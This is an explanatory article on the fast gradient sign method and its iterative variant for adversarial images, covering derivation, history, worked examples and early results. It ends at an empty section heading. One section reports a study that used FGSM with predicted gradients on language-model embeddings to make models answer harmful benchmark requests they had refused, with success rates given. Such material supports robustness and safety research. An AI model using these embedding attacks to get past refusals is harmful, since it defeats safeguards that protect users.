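# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Its Iterative Variant

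## What is an adversarial example, and what must an attacker know to make one?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image very slightly so that a trained image classifier mislabels it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method. For each number in the image, FGSM works out whether raising or lowering that number would increase the classifier's error. It then moves every number by the same small amount, each in the direction that increases the error. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) split this single step into a series of smaller ones and called the result the basic iterative method. Researchers use both methods to test how easily a classifier can be fooled and to make training data for classifiers that are harder to fool. The US National Institute of Standards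 and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still lists both.

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered in this way and that the classifier now gets wrong. Knowing what a classifier does with a picture helps explain how an attacker could compute one.

### From picture to loss

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three brightness values, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide and 224 high, so their input is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which the literature writes as x.

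A neural network passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers learned in training), adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the standard setup, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the final layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, here cat.

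Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is. For classifiers that number is usually the cross-entropy loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. If it shows a fox, the loss is −ln 0.09, or about 2.4. The loss is zero when the correct class has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

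Raising the loss therefore lowers the probability of the correct label, but it does not guarantee a mistake. If the cat's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51, the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.67 and the predicted label is still cat.

### The input gradient

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to find how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Training then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, while the image stays fixed.

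We can also use the chain rule to calculate the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, with the weights held fixed. These rates form the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ. The attack adjusts the input to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it, as explained in the FGSM tutorial for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, the input gradient has 150,528 entries. An entry of 0.002 (per pixel level) means that raising the corresponding pixel value by one level adds about 0.002 to the loss, and an entry of −0.001 means that lowering the value by one level adds about 0.001. These effects are tiny and hold only for small changes, but there are many of them, and backpropagation computes them all in one pass. An attacker who can't use backpropagation would have to change one value at a time and rerun the classifier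 after each change, 150,528 times for a single image.

### Errors of any kind and errors of a chosen kind

The perturbation, η, is the difference between the altered input and the original, so the altered input is x + η. For an adversarial example, η must be small and deliberately chosen, and the classifier must have got the original right. The last condition is easy to forget when reading success rates, but Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who wants any error at all needs no change in the other 20% of cases. Usage also varies, and Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce an "adversarial image", whether or not the classifier misclassifies it.

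In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the true class and accepts any wrong label that results. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog, and lowers the loss for that label. The difference matters most when there are many classes. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs and the usual dataset for testing attacks, has 1,000 classes, several of which are dog breeds. Kurakin and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

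Some target classes are also harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest one and the hardest one.

Older security papers use different terms for untargeted and targeted attacks. Biggio and Roli (2017) call them "error-generic" and "error-specific" in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, because "targeted" already meant an attack on a particular user or sample in the security literature.

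### What the attacker has to know

To compute an input gradient, an attacker needs the network's architecture, its weights, and a label for the loss. The attacker can usually determine the label by looking at the picture. The weights are the main requirement, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues define the term as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but an attacker who has the trained weights doesn't need that data to run backpropagation.

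White-box access is a strong assumption, because a company that offers a classifier over the internet does not normally release the weights. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers make the assumption anyway to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change between queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also compute an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target model too. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

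Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures. This objection seems right, so "black-box" mainly means that the attacker doesn't know the model's weights.

### Measuring the change

Two norms are common measures of a perturbation's size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

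Suppose a grey picture has three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The perturbation is (3, −4, 0). Its L∞ norm is 4, the size of the biggest change, and its L2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. If the attacker instead changes all three pixels by 4, the L∞ norm is still 4, but the L2 norm rises to √48, about 6.9. A limit on the L∞ norm therefore allows the attacker to change every pixel by the full limit at once.

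The L∞ and L2 norms can rank perturbations of a full-sized image in opposite orders. Changing all 150,528 values by 8 levels gives an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 3,100. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 in both norms, so it is a much larger change than the first by L∞ but a much smaller one by L2. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is better and note that neither perfectly measures what people see.

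FGSM and the basic iterative method both work under an L∞ limit. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, the most that any single value may change:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Kurakin and colleagues count ε in pixel levels out of 255, so with ε = 8, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Many other papers first divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ε of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, and 16 becomes about 0.063. Conversely, an ε of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale is 25.5 levels. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library for running such attacks, avoids confusion between the scales by dividing every value by the width of the allowed range before it measures a distance.

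Published values of ε can still mislead. The best-known picture in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper has an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to one level, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The 0.007 refers to the scale that the classifier, GoogLeNet, uses after converting the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 0.007 × 255, or about 1.8 levels.

### Two discoveries in 2013

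People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when two groups showed that spammers could get past a linear spam filter by changing a few well-chosen words. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so changing the words with the largest weights has the most effect.

It was much less clear how to attack a nonlinear classifier, and for a while some researchers took that as a sign of safety. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, which they credited to the nonlinearity. But the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector would resist an attack made for a nonlinear one.

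Such an attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the year is that of the online copy), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's output step by step and pulled the input back whenever it moved beyond a maximum distance from the original. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, it altered a "3" so that a linear classifier classified it as a "7", although it hardly looked like one.

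Their main experiment was on PDF malware. The detector counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker who could not see the detector and trained a substitute on only 100 files did nearly as well. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their output was so flat in places that the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. Steering the search towards regions with many legitimate files overcame this problem.

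Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reached a similar result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), though their aim was to understand what deep networks learn, not to attack them. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost impossible to see. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

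The size of the change explained little of the effect. On handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues made one small network misclassify every image with an average distortion of 0.065 (the root of the mean squared change per pixel). The same network misclassified only 4.3% of images under random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large. For the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two levels on a 255-level pixel scale. AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich in the examples they printed.

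### Why a cheaper method was worth having

The ostriches took a good deal of computation. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that would produce a chosen label l while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a compromise between the two aims:

$$c\,\|\eta\|_2 + J(x + \eta,\, l) \quad \text{with every value of } x + \eta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

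The first term increases with distance, and the second decreases as the model's prediction moves towards the label l. The minimisation used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that keeps a short record of recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The box is the legal range of pixel values. Each run takes many steps, and each step needs at least one new gradient.

The attacker also has to choose the constant c, which sets how heavily the optimisation penalises distance from the original image. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its old label; if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that no particular c guarantees a misclassification, so the attacker has to search over values of c and repeat the whole optimisation for each. A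 search over ten values, with twenty steps per run, would take at least 200 passes of backpropagation for one image.

This hardly matters for a handful of demonstration pictures, but it matters a lot for adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The model's weights keep changing, so old examples become outdated and new ones must be made throughout training. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, so one fresh set of examples would take 12 million passes at 200 passes per image, or 60,000 with a method that needs one pass per image.

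Szegedy and colleagues had already found some benefit from training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it, and got a small digit-recognition network below 1.2% test error, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size regularised with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). But Goodfellow and colleagues judged the procedure impractical as long as each example required its own constrained optimisation.

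L-BFGS looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error. FGSM instead fixes the size of the perturbation beforehand and looks for the perturbation of that size that raises the loss the most, which is closer to how Biggio and colleagues had posed the problem. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was "designed to be fast, rather than optimal", and an attacker who uses it may change an image more than is needed to cause the error.

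## How does the fast gradient sign method compute its perturbation?

Finding the exact perturbation that does the most damage within the budget ε is impractical for a large network, because the loss is a complicated function of 150,528 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a much simpler function that is accurate close to the original image, then solved the simpler problem exactly.

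### The derivation

Write g for the input gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each input value. For a small perturbation, the total change in the loss is roughly the sum of the separate effects:

$$J(x + \eta, y) \approx J(x, y) + g \cdot \eta, \qquad g \cdot \eta = g_1\eta_1 + g_2\eta_2 + \dots + g_n\eta_n$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as linear in η. The term J(x, y) doesn't depend on η, so the attacker only has to maximize g·η while keeping every |ηᵢ| at or below ε.

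The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can settle each term of the sum without looking at the others. Suppose ε is 8 pixel levels and one entry of the gradient is 0.002. The product 0.002 × ηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ = +8, which adds 0.016 to the loss. If the entry is −0.001, the best choice is ηᵢ = −8, which adds 0.008. In general the best ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it adds ε|gᵢ|. Over the whole image this gives

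$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \eta = \epsilon\,(|g_1| + |g_2| + \dots + |g_n|) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The sum of absolute values on the right is called the L1 norm of the gradient. If an entry is exactly zero, every choice of ηᵢ is equally good under the approximation. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) sets sign(0) to 0, which leaves that value unchanged.

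The perturbation depends on the signs of the gradient's entries, not their sizes. A pixel value whose gradient is a thousand times smaller than its neighbour's still moves just as far. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so leaving one value unchanged doesn't let the attacker change another by more. The attacker therefore benefits from changing a value even when the gain is tiny.

The sign step is optimal for the linear approximation of the loss, and nearly optimal for the true loss when ε is small. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) puts the gap in loss between the sign step and the best possible perturbation at order ε², so halving a small ε cuts the gap to roughly a quarter. The lemma does not give the size of the gap at a particular ε, such as 8/255, which depends on how sharply the loss curves near the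 image, and therefore on whether deep networks are close enough to linear.

### Why the sign appears

Nothing about neural networks puts the sign into the formula. It comes from the L∞ limit, and a different limit gives a different perturbation.

Suppose the attacker must instead keep the Euclidean length of the perturbation at or below ε. The input values now compete for a shared budget, because a larger change to one leaves less for the rest, and it pays to spend more on the values with large gradients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·η is never greater than the length of g times the length of η, and it reaches that bound when the two point in the same direction. The best perturbation is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

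$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g \cdot \eta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives both results side by side, using Hölder's inequality for the L∞ case. Lyu and colleagues give one formula that covers every norm of the form ‖η‖ₚ = (Σ|ηᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p):

$$\eta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

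At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the rescaled gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the perturbation approaches that of FGSM, which changes every value by ε. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation becomes concentrated entirely in the value with the largest gradient.

The same mathematics describes some training algorithms. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives sign descent as steepest descent under an L∞ limit. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) also pairs the L∞ limit with the gradient's sign and the L2 limit with the normalised gradient.

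The symbol ε means different things under the two limits. An L2 limit of 8 pixel levels, spread over 150,528 values, lets a typical value change by only about 0.02 of a level.

An attacker could also stay within the L∞ limit by scaling the gradient so that its largest entry has size ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes this among the one-step methods it compares. When a few gradient entries are much larger than the rest, this method changes most of the input by much less than the limit allows. If 10 of 1,000 entries have size 0.01 and the other 990 have size 0.001, the sign step raises the approximate loss by 1.09ε, and the scaled gradient raises it by about 0.2ε.

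Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on examples made with the scaled gradient helped much less than training on FGSM examples. They guessed that the scaled-gradient examples are easier for a model to handle. They also found that rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples, so the sign isn't essential to fooling a network.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), a widely used reference, omits the sign and writes the FGSM step as x + ε∇J. Taken literally, this formula gives a step that grows and shrinks with the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient usually becomes very small when a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, so the printed formula would barely change those images. Taking the sign removes the gradient's overall scale, so the step stays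 at ε unless the gradient is exactly zero.

### The algorithm

An attacker with the model's weights proceeds as follows.

1. Run the image x through the network to get the class probabilities. This is the forward pass.
2. Choose a label y and compute the loss J(x, y).
3. Run backpropagation from the loss all the way to the input to get g. This is the backward pass.
4. Replace every entry of g with its sign.
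5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
6. Clip the result, so that every value lies in the valid range.
7. Run the altered image through the network again to see whether the label has changed.

Clipping matters for very bright and very dark pixels. With ε = 8, a value of 250 with a positive sign would become 258, so clipping sets it to 255, the 8-bit maximum. The clipped sign step is still the best answer to the simplified problem, because each value moves as far in the direction of its sign as ε and the pixel range allow. The same isn't true of the L2 step, because clipping one value leaves room under the L2 limit to change others more.

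The original formula doesn't include clipping, and Papernot and colleagues make it optional in their library. Inkawhich's (2018) PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation*, always clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping matters a lot for the handwritten digits in that tutorial because most of their pixels are completely black, and it leaves a black pixel unchanged when the sign of its gradient is negative.

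The tutorial's code computes the gradient with respect to normalised pixel values but applies the perturbation to the original ones. Normalisation subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel value and divides the result by 0.3081. Dividing by a positive number changes the size of each gradient entry but not its sign, so the perturbation is still correct. An attacker using the raw gradient would have to account for the rescaling.

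### Choosing the label

The standard method uses the true label in the second step. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the label that the model predicts for the original image instead, because a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to recover the true label from the perturbation, which makes it look more robust than it is. The change affects the perturbation only for images that the model already misclassifies.

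Inkawhich's code avoids the question by attacking only images that the model classifies correctly. It still computes accuracy over all test images, so the result reflects both the model's ordinary mistakes and those the attack caused.

For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired wrong label into the loss and reverses the sign of the step:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{target}}))$$

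The sign is negative because the attacker now wants a low loss, meaning a high probability for the target label. Kurakin and colleagues target either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability, and they call the second version the one-step least-likely-class method. Carlini and Wagner give only the targeted form of FGSM, so their formula has a minus sign where the original has a plus. Some papers instead maximize a score, such as the target's logit, so their targeted step has a plus sign.

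The difference between the two forms is easiest to see by writing out the gradient. For cross-entropy loss with softmax, where z_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability, the gradient for the label y is

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself and away from the label y, with a strength equal to its current probability. In the earlier example of a picture with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, an untargeted attack on the cat label weights the pull towards dog by 0.24 and the pull towards fox by 0.09. Untargeted FGSM therefore tends to push an image towards the wrong classes that already have the highest probabilities, which helps to explain why so many of its errors on ImageNet swap one dog breed for another. An attacker who wants the model to output "fox" has to use the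 targeted form. If there are only two classes, the targeted and untargeted forms produce the same perturbation, because lowering the probability of one class always raises that of the other.

### What it costs

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per image, plus a second forward pass if the attacker wants to check the result. Unlike the method of Szegedy and colleagues, it does not search over a constant or optimise repeatedly. Lyu and colleagues estimate that computing such a perturbation for every training image roughly doubles training time, a small enough increase to make adversarial training practical.

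FGSM is fast because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and then takes a full step of size ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. But if the gradient changes along the way, the step may increase the loss less than expected.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a linear classifier multiplies its four inputs by the weights w = (1, −2, 3, −1) and adds the products to get a score. It predicts class A if the score is above zero and class B if it is below. The input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), on a scale from 0 to 1, belongs to class A. Its score is 0.6 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

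To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score. The loss gradient is a negative multiple of w, so its signs are (−1, +1, −1, +1), the opposite of the weights' signs. With ε = 0.12, the perturbation is (−0.12, +0.12, −0.12, +0.12). Each change lowers the score by 0.12 times the size of the corresponding weight. The sizes of the weights add up to 7, so the score falls by 0.84, from 0.70 to −0.14, and the classifier now predicts class B.

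Scaling the raw gradient so that its largest entry is also 0.12 in magnitude gives (−0.04, +0.08, −0.12, +0.04). The third value moves as far as before, but the other three move less than they could. The score falls by only 0.60, to 0.10, and the prediction is still class A.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | | |
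| Original input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | A |
| Sign step, ε = 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.62 | −0.14 | B |
| Gradient scaled to a largest change of 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.10 | A |
| Gradient scaled to the same L2 length as the sign step | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.56 | −0.23 | B |

The last row compares the two directions under the L2 norm, where the sign step has a length of 0.24. A perturbation of that length along the gradient lowers the score by 0.93, more than the sign step does, but it changes the third value by 0.19, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.12. Which direction is better therefore depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation.

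The sign step lowers the score by 7ε, so it flips the prediction once ε exceeds 0.10. The scaled gradient lowers the score by 5ε, so ε must exceed 0.14 to flip the prediction.

If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, the sign step lowers the probability of class A from 0.67 to 0.47. The loss rises from 0.40 to 0.77, which is more than the 0.68 that the first-order approximation predicts, because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. The sign step is still the best possible one, since the loss always rises when the score falls and no other perturbation within the limit lowers the score further. For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM therefore finds the perturbation that maximises the loss at every ε.

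### Why many inputs make small changes powerful

The example needed changes of 0.12, or about 31 pixel levels, which would be easy to see in a photograph. Much smaller changes are enough for photographs because they contain many more values.

Goodfellow and colleagues put this in a short formula. If a linear score has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the sign step moves the score by

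$$\epsilon \times (|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon\,m\,n$$

The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε no matter how many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

A linear score on a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, or one pixel level, the sign step changes the score by 0.01/255 per input. That is about 0.00004, too little to matter alone, but the changes all have the same sign and together lower the score by about 5.9. A logistic classifier with a score of 5 gives the correct class a probability above 99%. After the sign step, the score is −0.9 and the probability is about 29%.

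Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one level, about half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of n:

$$\frac{0.01}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.015$$

The sign step is about 388 times as effective, although the two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about zero-mean noise. Its expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero, and it often lowers the loss instead of raising it. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that a digit classifier withstood random noise much larger than the perturbations that fooled it every time.

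The calculation assumes that weights don't get smaller as the number of inputs, n, grows. This is questionable because networks with more inputs per unit often start training with smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the sign step's effect on the score grows with √n instead of n. Its advantage over random noise is a factor of √n in both cases, so the comparison with noise is more reliable than the prediction of how far the score moves.

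### The first results, in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers of the time, none of which was trained against attacks. Most of the tests used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. One used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the maxout networks in the table, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

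| Model | Data | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model is the two-class linear case, where FGSM is exact. It misclassified 1.6% of the original 3s and 7s and 99% of the altered ones. In this linear case the perturbation depends only on the label, so every 3 receives the same pattern of changes and every 7 receives its exact opposite. Goodfellow and colleagues printed this pattern and wrote that a person would not recognise it as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

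Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, so an error rate of 99.9% shows that the attack steers the classifier away from the correct answer rather than just destroying information in the image. The maxout network made fewer errors than the softmax classifier but was much more confident in them.

An ε of 0.25 is a large change, about 64 pixel levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST images are almost purely black and white. Each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a grey shift of 0.25 shouldn't confuse a classifier, and people can easily read the altered digits. The argument is reasonable for digits but doesn't apply to photographs, where shades of grey carry information.

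The preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 data a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not 10% of the brightness range. There is no simple way to convert it to pixel levels.

Two simple remedies also failed in tests on MNIST at ε = 0.25. The first was a model trained to describe the digits themselves as well as label them, because it might recognise altered images as unnatural. It misclassified 97.5% of them. The second averaged the outputs of twelve separately trained maxout networks, in case their individual errors cancelled out. An attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%.

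In the best-known example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When given only the pattern of signs as an image, it labelled that "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. So the gibbon label came from combining the perturbation with the panda photograph, not from a faint picture of a gibbon in the perturbation.

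According to the caption, this ε corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to alter the published 8-bit image. The two descriptions don't fully agree, since a change of a full level would normally survive in an 8-bit file. In any case, the demonstration relied on feeding numbers directly into the network, and saving the altered panda as an ordinary image might have erased the attack.

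### Predicting the gradient

The backward pass is the slowest part of FGSM on a large model. In May 2026, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, showed how to leave it out. While a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers called a hidden state. Ciosek and colleagues found that a simple linear formula can estimate the input gradient from the hidden state:

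$$\hat{g} = A\,h(x) + b$$

To find A and b, they run forward and backward passes on a set of training inputs, record the hidden states and true gradients, and fit the formula by linear regression. An attack then needs only a forward pass, which can stop at the layer whose hidden state the formula uses. The attacker multiplies that hidden state by A, adds b, takes the signs and steps by ε as usual.

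They tested the method on language models instead of image classifiers. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack perturbs these numbers in place of pixels. An attack succeeded if the model answered a harmful request that it had previously refused. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection for such tests.

| Model | Success rate, true gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient |
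|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, the number of perturbations per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5. The success rate fell by nearly half, but successes per second still rose by 532%, from 0.65 to 4.11. The faster attack is therefore useful for somebody who needs many adversarial examples and doesn't mind which inputs they come from, but not for somebody who wants to know whether a particular input can be attacked.

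The predictions were fairly crude. In a related test of the L2 version on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the correct sign for about 61% of the entries, compared with 50% for guessing. This can be enough, probably because small effects add up over many inputs. If all the entries had equal size, 61% correct signs minus 39% wrong ones would leave 22% of the full effect. In the example with 150,528 inputs, that would move the score by about 1.3, roughly 85 times as much as random signs would.

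The method did worse on JailbreakBench, a second collection of harmful requests. FGSM's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22% with the true gradient to 4% with the predicted one, and on the other two models it fell from 6% to zero. Each test used only 50 requests, so 4% is two successes, but the drop on Qwen2.5-3B is too large to attribute to chance.

Fitting the formula for the L2 version on Qwen2.5-3B took about 160 to 260 seconds, and the attacker had to make between 1,280 and 2,113 perturbations before the method saved any time overall. A new model needs a new fit, and a different kind of input may need one too. The attacker still needs white-box access to record the true gradients for the fit and to read the hidden states during the attack.

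## Why does one straight step fool a network that is not linear?

FGSM computes the best perturbation for a linear model and applies it to a network that is not linear. This single step often finds an adversarial example, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Before 2014, researchers tended to blame adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but which a random draw almost never hits. If adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets like that, a single long step in a direction fixed in advance should miss them.

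### The argument from linearity

An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every pixel value changes by less than that. A linear classifier with enough inputs may not, because thousands of tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction add up to a large change in the score.

Engineers often build networks from units that respond linearly or almost linearly over much of their range. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its response has two straight pieces. A maxout unit's response also has straight pieces. Designers like such units because they are easy to train, whereas a flat response provides no gradient for training. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, so designers carefully tune sigmoid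 networks to stay mostly in the middle, where the curve is almost straight.

If networks are nearly linear for these reasons, the best perturbation for the linear approximation should also fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues treat the success of FGSM as evidence that networks are nearly linear. This evidence is indirect because a loss that curves sharply upwards also rises along its gradient.

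*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this more directly by moving an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction, through a range of positive and negative values of ε, and plotting the ten logits of a maxout network. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear". Once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples filled continuous stretches of the line. The plot covers one image and one network, so it illustrates the claim more than it establishes it.

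On this view, the exact direction of the step matters little, because any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one causes an error. The 2026 attack by Ciosek and colleagues fits this view, since it used crudely predicted gradients and still worked on language models.

### Models that are not linear

The argument also predicts that a model with a very different response should behave differently under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the input x with a template μ for each class:

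$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\left((x - \mu)^\top \beta\,(x - \mu)\right)$$

The matrix β makes the exponent negative away from the template μ, so the output is high only near μ and decreases in every direction away from it. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in the direction of the weights.

At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Its average confidence on clean images was 60.6%. The outputs for the ten digits need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. The maxout network was highly confident when it was wrong. A user could therefore catch most of the RBF network's errors by rejecting answers with low confidence. However, the test used a single step, and an RBF unit's output barely changes far from its template, so a stronger attack might have found errors with higher confidence.

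Pure noise gave a similar contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 random inputs to classifiers trained on digits and counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error. The error rate was 98.35% for the maxout network, 59.8% for a softmax classifier with no hidden layer, and 0% for the RBF network. Linear scores become more extreme far from the training data, where random noise lies.

However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well. Every model they tried with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist the attack had high training error. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

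### Do different models make the same mistake?

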